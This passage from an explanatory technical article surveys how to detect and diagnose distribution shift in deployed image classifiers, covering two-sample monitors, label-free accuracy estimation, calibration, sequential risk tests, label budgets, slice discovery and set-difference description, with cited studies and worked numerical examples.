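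WATCH runs two such monitors. The main one measures strangeness by comparing the classifier's prediction with the true label, so it needs labels. The secondary one measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours, so it needs only the images. Together, they can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, an ordinary version of the main monitor raised an alarm when fewer than half the images were slightly brightened. The WATCH version, which reweights the older images to allow for covariate shift, raised no alarm until the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images.

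*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) describes a sequential method for detecting label shift that needs only the classifier's predictions. The method estimates how much more probable the recent predictions are if the class frequencies have changed than if they have not. Like the frequency estimates described above, it assumes pure label shift.

The label-free monitor's guarantee assumes that, without a shift, the images could have arrived in any order. Camera-trap images violate this assumption because they differ between day and night. If the reference set contains both day and night images, any sound test will raise an alarm for a window collected at midnight. Cobb and Van Looveren propose that users name a context, such as the time of day, and that the monitor react only to differences that the context can't explain. A midnight window would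 then be compared mostly with night images from the reference set. The user has to know in advance which changes are harmless. With time of day as the context, the monitor would ignore longer nights, even though they would lower the overall accuracy of a classifier that does badly at night.

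## Can the loss of accuracy be estimated without labels?

Two-sample tests can show that the images reaching a classifier have changed, but its users usually want to know how many more mistakes it now makes. Several methods estimate this from unlabelled images, and on some benchmarks the estimates are within a few percentage points of the true value. Each method makes an assumption about the shift that can't be confirmed from unlabelled images.

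### Alarms without harm

The last layer of most image classifiers turns the representation h into one score per class with a linear formula:

z = Wh + b

The classifier computes its scores as Wh + b, where h is the representation. The table of weights W and the list of constants b are fixed after training. If the representation changes by δ and Wδ = 0, the scores don't change, because W(h + δ) + b = Wh + b. For example, if the representation has only two numbers and the score is their sum, a large change from (3, 1) to (8, −4) leaves the score at 4.

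A long representation has many directions that the final layer ignores. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) used two public chest X-ray classifiers with representations of 1,024 numbers and final layers of 18 outputs. They moved the representations of 2,000 X-rays in these directions, at three strengths for each classifier. MMD on the representations raised an alarm all six times, while MMD on five of the outputs never did. No output changed by more than 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is rounding error, so the predictions stayed the same.

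They then altered the X-rays themselves with ten kinds of change, such as blur, rotation and extra brightness, at three strengths each. When given 200 altered images to compare with 200 reference images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, each raised an alarm 3% to 7% of the time. In a typical case, about 87% of the change in the representations (measured by squared distance) lay in directions that could not affect the five outputs.

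A lack of alarms from the representation monitor doesn't prove that the predictions are still accurate, either. To save computation, the monitor kept only 64 summary numbers per image, and it missed changes that these numbers did not capture. When the researchers directly shifted the outputs of two additional networks, the two larger shifts made the predictions worse. The output monitor detected those two shifts in both networks, but the representation monitor detected none.

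Badea and colleagues also tested which signals predict how much damage an image change does. One measure of damage was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the disease is present, 0 if not). They fitted a simple formula to nine kinds of image change on one classifier, then used it to predict the damage from the tenth kind on the other classifier. The shift in the average output probability best predicted how much the Brier score worsened, with an error of 0.0068, compared with 0.0148 for always guessing the average damage. The representation signals did no better than that guess.

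The order was reversed for lost AUC. MMD on the representations had 43% less error than the guess, and the shift in average probability had 63% more error. A uniform rise in the scores can worsen the Brier score without changing the AUC.

The exact result about ignored directions follows from algebra and holds for any network with a linear last layer. The findings on damage are weaker, partly because the two classifiers had AUCs of only 0.733 and 0.714 on the new X-rays, below the minimum of 0.75 set in advance. The researchers kept the classifiers but limited their claims to what each monitor measures. The monitors differed in the same way on two additional networks, which had AUCs of 0.765 and 0.772. The image changes were also artificial, so they may not resemble those caused by a new scanner.

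Results on real hospital data are similar. Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a tumour-detection model on the Camelyon17 tissue slides in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*. They used three hospitals with the same scanner as the reference and compared them with two hospitals that had different scanners. At both of these, MMD was about 25 times its normal variation within the reference set, but the model's AUC fell by about 0.25 at one and rose by 0.03 to 0.06 at the other. Measured by Mahalanobis distance, the shift was about twice as large at the hospital where AUC rose as at the one where it fell.

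Guan and Zhou also cite a 2024 study of chest X-rays by Kore and colleagues, who used MMD on representations to detect subtle changes, including some linked to COVID-19. According to Badea and colleagues, that study found that such monitors can detect changes that don't affect a classifier's overall performance.

### Counting the images with low confidence

The most common starting point for estimating accuracy is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the class it chooses. A calibrated classifier's average confidence equals its accuracy, so if its average confidence fell from 90% to 82%, it would be about 82% accurate.

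Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a method that relies less on calibration, called average thresholded confidence. It has three steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled validation images and count its errors. Say it gets 100 of 1,000 wrong.
2. Sort the images by confidence and find the level below which exactly 100 of them fall.
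3. Count the deployment images below that level. If there are 180 in 1,000, the estimated error is 18% and the estimated accuracy 82%.

The method assumes only that the number of low-confidence images still matches the number of errors when the images change. The 100 images below the threshold need not be the 100 that the classifier got wrong.

Garg and colleagues compared this method with others on photographs, satellite images and other data. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy for one kind of network. The third column is for an estimate based on how often two networks trained with different random seeds disagree. For the last column, the researchers measured confidence by the entropy of all the class probabilities, which is low when one class is much more likely than the others.

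| Test | Average confidence | Disagreement of two networks | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, damaged images | 11.9 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

An estimate that is off by one to four points is accurate enough to be useful. In the last two rows, the classes contained subgroups that were missing from the training data, and every method did much worse. So the estimates are least reliable where coverage fails, which is also where a classifier is likely to lose a lot of accuracy.

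Garg and colleagues also studied a simple mathematical model with one reliable feature and one shortcut. They proved that thresholded confidence estimates accuracy correctly when only the shortcut's link to the label changes. However, the estimate is too high if the easiest images disappear from the stream.

Guan and Zhou used a simpler signal on the tissue slides, the model's confidence, measured as twice the average distance of the tumour probability from 0.5. It fell by 0.05 to 0.06 at the hospital where the model did badly and rose by 0.09 to 0.12 at the other. They tested 20 batches of images from each hospital, but batches from the same hospital share a scanner and staining, so the evidence amounts to two comparisons. That is too few to show how often confidence and AUC change in the same direction.

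### Working out how common each class is

If only the class frequencies change, the classifier's predictions are enough to estimate the new frequencies. In *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) call this black-box shift estimation because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

With two classes, let π be the unknown prevalence. The classifier flags a share of diseased images equal to its sensitivity and a share of healthy ones equal to 1 − specificity, so

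positive rate = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and the classifier flags 34% of the images. Then

0.34 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

and π = 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30. If prevalence was 10% in validation, it has tripled.

Precision and accuracy can also be calculated from the estimated prevalence. The classifier flags 340 of every 1,000 images, and 270 of those are diseased, so precision is 79%, up from 50% before the shift. Accuracy stays at 90% because sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

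With more classes, a confusion matrix C replaces sensitivity and specificity. Its entry in row i and column j is the share of images of class j that the classifier assigns to class i. The predicted class frequencies equal C times the true ones, so multiplying them by the inverse of C gives the true frequencies. Lipton and colleagues require that the shift be a pure label shift, that every class in deployment also occur in the training data, and that C be invertible. C is not invertible if, for example, the classifier responds identically to two classes. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or calibrated.

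According to *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022), inverting the confusion matrix can amplify small errors in it. With two classes, the calculation divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 in the example. For a weak classifier with both at 0.6, the divisor is 0.2, so an error of one percentage point in the positive rate becomes an error of five points in the estimated prevalence.

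Prevalence is even harder to estimate for rare diseases, because a small error in specificity can cause a large error in the estimate. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95, but the validation set gave a specificity of 0.96. The classifier flags 5.85% of images, so the estimated prevalence is (0.0585 − 0.04) / 0.86, or 2.2%, more than double the true value.

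Lipton and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 with simulated label shifts, which guaranteed that the main assumption held. For real data, they suggest reweighting the validation images to match the estimated class frequencies, then comparing them with the incoming images by MMD. If the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce, label shift alone doesn't explain the change.

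### One set of images, three possible accuracies

Garg and colleagues proved that no method estimates accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Even someone who knew the whole training distribution p(x, y) and the distribution of incoming images p(x) could not work out the accuracy without an assumption about the shift that determines p(y|x), the correct labels for the new images.

The example with 34% flagged images shows why. Suppose the classifier flags an image exactly when it shows a certain spot. In training, 10% of patients are diseased, and the spot appears in 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. Half of the images with a spot therefore come from diseased patients, and so do 1.2% of the images without one. In deployment, 34% of images show a spot. At least three explanations fit:

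| What happened | Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disease became more common (label shift) | 30% | 90% | 79% |
| Spots became more common, but mean the same as before (covariate shift) | 18% | 82% | 50% |
| New scanner software adds false spots to healthy patients' images | 10% | 74% | 26% |

The unlabelled images are identical in all three cases. Black-box shift estimation gives the first answer because it assumes label shift. Average confidence gives the second, because a classifier calibrated on the training data has a confidence of 50% on images with a spot and 98.8% on the rest, which averages 82% over the deployment images. Neither method gives the third answer.

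Choosing between the explanations takes information from outside the images. A record of a scanner update would support the third, and a known outbreak would support the first. The causal direction also helps, since label shift is more plausible when the disease causes the appearance. The expected precision is 79%, 50% or 26% depending on the explanation, so a doctor checking 50 flagged images would usually be enough to tell which is closest.

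### When confidence no longer matches accuracy

Accuracy estimates based on average confidence fail when the network is poorly calibrated. Neural networks are often overconfident, and the usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's scores by a constant. Developers choose the constant so that confidence matches accuracy on validation images, but the same constant may not suit a different set of images. If predictions made with 90% confidence used to be right 90% of the time and are now right 70% of the time, the accuracy estimate for them is 20 percentage points too high.

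On the satellite images, average confidence missed the true accuracy by 33.5 points before temperature scaling and 12.8 points after. Thresholded confidence was off by about 3 points in both cases, so it is less sensitive to calibration. But it still fails if a shift makes a classifier less accurate without making it less confident, because the count of low-confidence images then stays the same.

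In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) compared ways to keep classifiers calibrated under dataset shift. They trained 420 models on eight tasks with realistic shifts, including new camera-trap sites, new mammography scanners, new clinics for retinal photographs and new staining of tissue slides. They measured calibration mainly by the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups.

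Adding some unrelated images to the validation images used for temperature scaling was the most effective fix for a single model. The researchers used photographs of textures, about a tenth as many as the validation images. This improved calibration on the shifted images even in medical tasks, presumably because the scaling had to account for images on which the model's confidence is meaningless. Methods designed specifically for shift were not reliably better.

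Fine-tuning a large pretrained model gave better calibration than training from scratch. Averaging the predictions of three models also helped, but adding texture images often made the calibration of these ensembles worse. Without any adjustment after training, combining label smoothing with entropy regularisation gave the lowest calibration error on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks. Label smoothing trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, and entropy regularisation penalises very confident predictions.

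Improving calibration under shift often worsened it on ordinary images. If a classifier were made less confident on all images, a monitor that estimates accuracy from confidence would report a loss before any shift had occurred. A developer has to choose which conditions to calibrate for, usually without knowing what the shift will be.

Another idea is to check whether a prediction survives small changes to the image. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, rotated images slightly, blurred them, changed their brightness and contrast, added noise and compressed them, then counted how often the predicted class stayed the same. On clean images, this count was worse than ordinary confidence at separating right from wrong predictions, and it took 8 to 15 times the computation. Their explanation is that a prediction can flip only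 if the gap between the top two scores is at most √2 times the distance that the change moves the scores. The gap is already part of the classifier's output, and among images with similar gaps, the distance moved gave almost no information about whether the prediction was right.

The check helped where confidence was misleading, such as on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, but not on kinds of shift absent from the data used to fit the method. On a set of retinal scans, many predictions were stable but wrong. This was partly because class frequencies differed between the training and test sets, and correcting for that difference removed about 40% of the gap between consistency and accuracy.

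### Estimating sensitivity, and simulating the shift

A clinic cares about missed cases as well as overall accuracy. According to Badea and colleagues, Flühmann and colleagues have extended the label-free methods to estimate the whole confusion matrix for chest X-rays, which can be used to calculate sensitivity and precision. Their estimates worked across several X-ray collections but failed under some controlled shifts.

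Sensitivity is hard to estimate this way because small errors in low probabilities can change it substantially. Suppose a classifier flags 100 of 1,000 images with an average disease probability of 0.70, and the other 900 have an average of 0.02. If the probabilities are right, 70 flagged images and 18 unflagged ones come from diseased patients, and sensitivity is 70 / 88, or 80%. If the true rate among unflagged images is 4%, 36 of them come from diseased patients and sensitivity is 66%, which is 14 points lower.

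If developers know which change is coming, they can simulate it on images that already have labels. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) did this for changes of scanner and patient group in chest X-rays, then compared the simulated change in performance with the change on real images. The correlation was 0.93, against 0.30 for the best conventional label-free method. When scanner and patient sex changed together, it was 0.85 against about 0.47. The rank correlation for single changes was only 0.49, so the simulation was better at telling large losses from small ones than at ordering similar ones. Changes of patient group were harder to predict than changes of scanner because their effects were smaller and more variable. This approach suits planned changes best, because nobody can simulate an unrecorded software update in advance.

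### Monitoring the errors themselves

Labels sometimes arrive late, for example when a biopsy result comes back. A monitor can then follow the error rate directly and ignore changes in the images that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test for this:

1. Choose a tolerance, such as a rise of 5 percentage points in the error rate.
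2. From labelled validation images, compute an upper bound on the original error rate.
3. As labels arrive in deployment, compute a lower bound on the average error rate so far.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The lower bound stays valid however often someone checks it. If the shift is harmless, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm is at most a chosen value, such as 5%. The test makes no assumption about the type of shift, so it also covers concept shift, and the images can keep changing while it runs.

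Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, had a zigzag drawn over them, or were moved to a different position. Only the moved digits consistently raised the network's error by more than the 10-point tolerance, although they look the least damaged to a person. On CIFAR-10, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful.

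The test uses the average error rate over all images so far, so it is slow to detect a rise in errors after a long good period. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 10,000 labelled images and then jumps to 30%. The average takes another 3,300 labelled images to reach 15%, and the alarm comes later still because of the margins in the two bounds. Starting a fresh test at every image avoids this delay but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the monitor runs for at least 1/δ images on average before a false alarm.

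Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, adapted the test to work without deployment labels. They train a second model on labelled data to predict how wrong the classifier will be on each image. These predictions are usually poor, so the method uses them only to separate likely errors from other images. It uses further labelled images to choose the cut-off that catches the most real errors while keeping the false discovery rate (the share of images marked as likely errors that are not errors) below 20%. In deployment, it tracks the share of images above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share has clearly risen.

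Predicting errors can be easier than classifying, because the second model may only have to recognise a group on which the classifier does badly. Amoukou and colleagues showed this with the celebrity portraits, in which classifiers often get blond men wrong. After 4,990 ordinary images, they switched to mostly portraits of blond men. The second model explained only 35% of the variation in error, but the method tracked the rise in errors almost as closely as a version that used the true labels. Averaging the predicted errors without the sorting step raised the alarm much later.

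Their larger tests used tables of data rather than images. With artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. With US census data from other states and years, it detected 48%, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A monitor of this kind can therefore miss about half of the harmful shifts even when few of its alarms are false.

The guarantee against false alarms requires that the share of images the second model marks as likely errors, but the classifier gets right, does not grow after deployment. Nobody can check this without labels, and a new scanner could break the assumption by making many easy images look difficult. The method can also miss kinds of error absent from the labelled data, because the second model has not learned to recognise them. When Badea and colleagues built such a model for chest X-rays, it explained only 6% to 8%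 of the variation in error, and its signals predicted damage to performance no better than guessing the average. They stress that they tested a weak version of the method, so the result doesn't show that the original fails.

### How many labels does a direct check need?

Labelling a random sample of deployment images avoids all these assumptions, and the sample needed is often smaller than people expect. For a true error rate e and n labelled images, the standard error of the measured rate is √(e(1 − e)/n). At an error rate of 10%, 140 labelled images give a 95% confidence interval of about ±5 percentage points, and 860 give about ±2. Halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

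The table shows how many labelled images a single check needs for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from a known accuracy of 90%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| True accuracy after the shift | Labelled images needed |
|---|---|
| 80% | 70 |
| 85% | 250 |
| 88% | 1,470 |

These numbers are minimums, because the original accuracy is also estimated from a sample. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, 1,000 labelled validation images left a margin of about 2.5 points on the original error rate. With a measured error of 10% and a tolerance of 5 points, the monitor would raise an alarm only when the lower bound on the deployment error passed 17.5%. Continuous monitoring also takes more labels than a single check. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a method meant to raise correct alarms sooner, using Podkopaev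 and Ramdas's test as the benchmark.

Direct checks require many more cases when a class is rare. At the cancer rate seen in the London breast screening services, finding the 150 to 200 cancers needed to measure sensitivity well would mean following up 19,000 to 25,000 women. A random sample of 250 mammograms would contain about two cancers, so it could reveal a rise in false alarms but not a fall in sensitivity.

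Routine work produces some labels, but they are rarely a random sample. At the cooker-hood factory in Turkey, the operator's checks of flagged regions measure the network's precision, but they can't reveal the defects it misses, because nobody rechecks the hoods it passes. The factory would have to inspect some of those too. The studies above include no factory images, so it is unknown how well confidence-based estimates would work on a production line.

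Confidence scores can still reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose 18% of the incoming images fall below a confidence threshold, and the classifier is wrong on 60% of those and 5% of the rest, an overall error of 14.9%. Sampling the two groups separately, with a third of the labels going to the low-confidence group, takes about 44% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. If the shift has made the confidence scores misleading, the saving shrinks, but the estimate remains valid as long as each group is weighted by its share of the images.

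## How can one find out which attribute changed?

The evaluators in Scotland could trace Mia's extra recalls to a software update because the scanners had stored their software version with every image. A two-sample test may show that this month's images differ from the reference set, but it usually doesn't show whether the camera, the weather or the patients changed.

Finding the changed attribute involves two tasks. Slice discovery looks for groups of images on which the classifier often fails, and it needs correct labels for some images to identify errors. Set comparison describes in words how two collections of images differ, and it needs no labels. Either can mislead on its own, because a classifier may fail on a group that is no more common than before, and the most obvious difference between two collections may not affect accuracy.

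### Domino: clusters of similar mistakes

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search for weak slices in three steps:

1. **Embed.** A model such as CLIP turns each labelled validation image into a vector, in a space that also contains phrases. For chest X-rays, the researchers trained similar models on images and their reports.
2. **Slice.** A mixture model sorts the images into clusters that look alike and share the same kind of mistake.
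3. **Describe.** Domino averages the vectors in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. It returns the phrase closest to the result, from a list of thousands.

In the second step, the probability that an image belongs to cluster j is proportional to

P(j) · P(z|j) · [P(y|j) · P(ŷ|j)]^γ

Here z is the image's vector, y its correct label and ŷ the classifier's prediction. Within a cluster, the vectors follow a multidimensional bell curve. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

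For example, a classifier might call a badger a fox in a picture that could belong to cluster A or cluster B. The clusters are equally common, and 90% of the pictures in each show badgers, but the classifier answers "fox" for 10% of cluster A and 80% of cluster B. The picture looks four times as typical of A as of B. With γ = 0, the method ignores the classifier's mistakes, and the probability that the picture belongs to B is 1/5. With γ = 1, A's score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36 and B's is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, so the probability of B rises to 2/3. Cluster B therefore tends to collect similar-looking badgers that the classifier mistakes for foxes, perhaps because the pictures were taken at night.

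Domino was tested on 1,235 constructed cases, each with a known weak slice, using everyday photographs, portraits, chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings. A slice was weak because it was rare in training, because its class was correlated with another attribute, or because some of its training labels were wrong. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name (or a synonym) first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%.

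Domino found only 36% of the slices, and that figure overstates how well it would work in practice. The scoring used whichever of Domino's clusters best matched the known slice, but a user who doesn't already know the slice can't tell which cluster that is. For correlated attributes in photographs, Domino's mixture model did worse than simply grouping images by their correct and predicted labels.

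On photographs, precision was nearly 15 points higher with CLIP vectors than with the tested classifier's own representations, which may lack the attribute that causes the errors. The gap was much smaller for correlated attributes, presumably because a network that relies on a shortcut has to represent it.

### Choosing high-error images that are neighbours

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, select the images of a slice directly. They link each image to its nearest neighbours in CLIP's space, so that similar pictures form a dense web. Each image i then gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and a solver finds the weights that maximise

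Σ w_i L_i + λ ΣΣ w_i w_j q_ij

L_i is the classifier's loss on image i, and q_ij is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. The first sum favours images with high loss, the second favours images that are neighbours, and λ balances the two. The weights can add up to at most a set fraction of the number of images in the dataset, and the images with the largest weights form the slice. To find another slice, the researchers remove this one and run the method again.

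They compared it with Domino on 886 of the public test cases. The table gives precision@10, the share of the ten images ranked most typical of a discovered slice that belong to the known slice.

| Why the slice was weak | Domino | Manifold compactness |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated attribute | 36% | 47% |
| Rare in training | 53% | 61% |
| Wrong labels | 52% | 61% |

The new method also had much denser webs, but the method maximises density, so density is weak evidence of quality and precision is the fairer comparison.

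The method also produced plausible slices when no weakness had been planted. For blond people in the celebrity portraits, the classifier's accuracy was 76.4% overall and 33.8% in the slice, and a sample of images from the slice showed only men. In driving scenes, the slices for pedestrians and traffic lights showed night pictures. For healthy patients in a chest X-ray collection, accuracy was 91.0% overall and 63.3% in a slice whose sampled images were all taken from the side. The researchers inferred what the images in each slice had in common from small samples, so these descriptions are less certain than the accuracies.

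### Slices from named concepts

A phrase from CLIP describes what a group of images has in common, which may be unrelated to why the classifier failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then compute the class from those predictions alone.

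CB-SLICE takes the misclassified validation images, switches each concept on and off, and keeps the concepts that change the predicted class most. It then clusters the images by the model's scores for these concepts and describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect whether an image belongs to it.

In one cluster from Waterbirds, the model classified landbirds as waterbirds after wrongly predicting "medium size". About 94% of medium-sized birds in the dataset are waterbirds. The model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds on water, so the background alone does not explain the errors.

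CB-SLICE had a precision@10 of 0.78 to 0.83 on Waterbirds, depending on how the model was trained, compared with 0.62 to 0.72 for Domino on the same models. On the celebrity portraits, CB-SLICE scored 0.84 to 0.92 and Domino scored 0.63 to 0.64. However, the models' concept labels included background and hair colour, the attributes that defined the known slices, and Domino received no such list. The comparison therefore shows how well CB-SLICE works when someone has already recorded the right attribute.

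A developer whose network isn't a concept bottleneck model would also have to train one, or build one on top of the existing network, and the new model might make different mistakes from the original.

### Clustering X-rays by their frequency spectrum

A network's representations of images can lack details that don't help it classify, so clustering them may miss failures linked to sharpness or noise. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* therefore groups the images by their frequency spectrum. A Fourier transform splits each image into wave patterns from coarse to fine, and averaging their strength over all directions at each level of detail gives a short profile of the image. Fine patterns are weak in a blurred X-ray and strong in a noisy one.

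The distance between two images is 1 minus the correlation of their profiles, so multiplying all the pixel values by a constant doesn't change it. An algorithm then merges the most similar profiles into clusters. Clustering requires no labels, but measuring the classifier's AUC in each cluster does.

The researchers trained networks on X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from that source and three others. When they split the pooled test images into 2 to 10 clusters, the AUC varied more between clusters than between random groups of the same sizes and class mix, in some cases nearly twice as much. Chance and class imbalance are therefore unlikely to explain the differences.

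The evidence for individual clusters is weaker. For fluid around the lungs in the NIH images, the worst group had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 for all images. Splitting the same images by age, sex or viewing direction gave AUCs between 0.824 and 0.863. But the paper's figures show that the worst group combines every cluster with fewer than ten images. Its members have little in common except unusual spectra.

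In a Spanish X-ray collection, the catch-all group had a higher AUC than the full test set for two of the three findings, and neither visible features nor patient records readily explained the differences. An unusual spectrum is a reason to check an X-ray more carefully, but it doesn't show which attribute changed.

### Do people draw the right conclusions from a slice?

Most of these methods require a person to work out what the images in a slice have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested how well people do this. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 slices of 20 everyday photographs and wrote down where they thought an object-recognition network failed, such as on photographs of broccoli on pizza. The slices came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the network's errors.

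To check each conclusion, the researchers collected up to 40 photographs that fitted the description and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted the conclusion as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They could check 136 of the 180 conclusions:

| Source of the slice | Correct conclusions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

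Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The participants had experience with machine learning, but more than a quarter of the conclusions they drew from Domino's slices were still wrong.

Descriptions of coherent slices were no more reliable. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the descriptions from the two algorithms. Benchmarks such as Domino's measure whether a method recovers a coherent group, so they don't directly test whether the descriptions are correct.

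The algorithms' preference for errors probably explains the result. Suppose a network misses 20% of stop signs, with or without snow. An algorithm that favours errors could return 20 snowy stop signs, 18 of which the network missed. Anyone looking at them would blame the snow. A fresh sample of snowy stop signs, chosen without regard to errors, would show a miss rate of about 20%, the same as without snow.

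Three participants looked at each slice, and they also disagreed with each other: for 75% of the algorithms' slices, at least one gave a different description from the others. A team can therefore collect several explanations for a slice and test each one.

### Describing how two sets of images differ

Set comparison can start as soon as unlabelled deployment images arrive. Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language*, built a system for it called VisDiff:

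1. Draw 20 images at random from each set and have a model write a caption for each.
2. Give the captions to a language model, GPT-4, and ask it for possible differences. Repeat with new samples and pool the answers.
3. Use CLIP to score every image in both sets against each proposed phrase. Rank the phrases by how well these scores separate the sets, measured by AUC, and drop those that fail a t-test at the 5% level.

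The captions supply ideas from a few images, and CLIP then checks each idea cheaply on all of them.

VisDiff was tested on 187 pairs of image sets with a known difference. On the 50 hardest pairs, such as people doing yoga in the mountains and people meditating there, its top-ranked description of the difference scored 61%, and the best of its top five scored 80%. On the 50 easiest pairs, the scores were 88% and 99%. Partial matches received half marks.

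VisDiff also found differences between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, although Recht and colleagues had tried to make ImageNetV2 match ImageNet. For example, the phrase "people posing for a picture" described ImageNetV2's dining table images more often than ImageNet's.

### When only a few images differ

In VisDiff's test pairs, nearly every image shows the difference, but a shift in deployment may affect only one image in twenty. A random sample of 20 images would then contain one affected image on average, and none 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). The language model would therefore often receive captions with no sign of the shift.

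*LatentDiff* (Flora, Thopalli and colleagues, 2026) uses every image instead of a small sample. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each image's CLIP vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to a single visual concept. LatentDiff compares how strongly each feature responds in the two image sets, picks the features that differ most, and names them with the closest words from a list of 20,000 common English words.

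Some concepts may have no corresponding feature, so LatentDiff also trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart, as in the classifier two-sample test. It captions the ten images most typical of each set and uses a language model to describe the difference.

The tests used pairs of photo collections that mostly showed the same thing. For example, both might show dogs, but one would include some with surfboards and the other some with motorcycles. The differing images made up between about 5% and 50% of a collection. Methods were scored on how close in meaning their answers were to the true object, where 1 means identical.

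| Method | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VisDiff | 0.30 |
| LatentDiff, dictionary features only | 0.55 |
| LatentDiff, both methods combined | 0.68 |

VisDiff tended to do worse as the differing images became rarer, while LatentDiff's dictionary features were almost unaffected. The dictionary features also took about one hour to run, compared with 5.4 hours for VisDiff. On VisDiff's own hardest pairs, where nearly all the images differ, their lead over VisDiff shrank, with scores of 0.55 against 0.52.

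An answer with a similarity of 0.55 can be related to the true attribute without naming it. When the true object was a horse, "pasture" scored 0.58. The score also counts only the best of LatentDiff's five top features. The exact word or a synonym was among its top five answers in 24% of cases. In a test on about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, the average similarity was 0.41, and the answer for the missing category "protective cover" was "armor". A developer can use such answers to decide where to look, but somebody still has to examine the images.

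### Attribute profiles

In a simpler comparison, Gare and colleagues use CLIP to score every image against a fixed list of attribute words, average each word's scores over each dataset, and subtract one average from the other. Compared with ImageNet, the scores for "colorless", "gray" and "cartoon" rose most in ImageNet-Sketch, while those for colour words fell. In ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, the scores for "cartoon", "painting" and "tattooed" rose.

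These results are correct but easy to get, since anyone can see that a sketch has no colour. Averaging also dilutes rare changes. If snow raises an image's score for "snowy" by 4 points but appears in only 5% of the new images, the average rises by 0.2 points. Attribute profiles therefore suit a change that affects most images, such as a new camera that produces duller colours.

### Dividing a drop in accuracy among its causes

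Once developers have labelled some deployment images, they can measure the drop in accuracy and ask how much each change contributed. Take a wildlife classifier whose accuracy is 95% on clear days, 90% on foggy days, 80% on clear nights and 55% on foggy nights. At a new site, the share of night pictures rises from 10% to 60%, and so does the share of foggy ones. If fog is equally common by day and by night, the accuracies are:

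| What has changed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.8% |
| Only the share of night pictures | 84.3% |
| Only the share of foggy pictures | 89.3% |
| Both | 75.8% |

Night alone accounts for 8.5 points of the 17-point drop and fog alone for 3.5. The remaining 5 points come from the combination, because images of foggy nights are especially hard to classify.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide the drop using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result fairly among players, which here are the distributions that changed. Each distribution's share is its average contribution over all the orders in which the changes could happen. Night accounts for 8.5 points if it comes before fog and 13.5 if it comes after, an average of 11. Fog accounts for 3.5 points if it comes first and 8.5 if it comes second, an average of 6. The two shares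 add up to the full drop of 17 points.

The two middle rows of the table describe situations that never occurred. Zhang and colleagues estimate them by applying importance weights to the original labelled images. With 1,000 such images, the standard error of each estimate is about 2 points. The number of combinations doubles with every added attribute, so ten attributes make 1,024. When there are many attributes, they use approximations.

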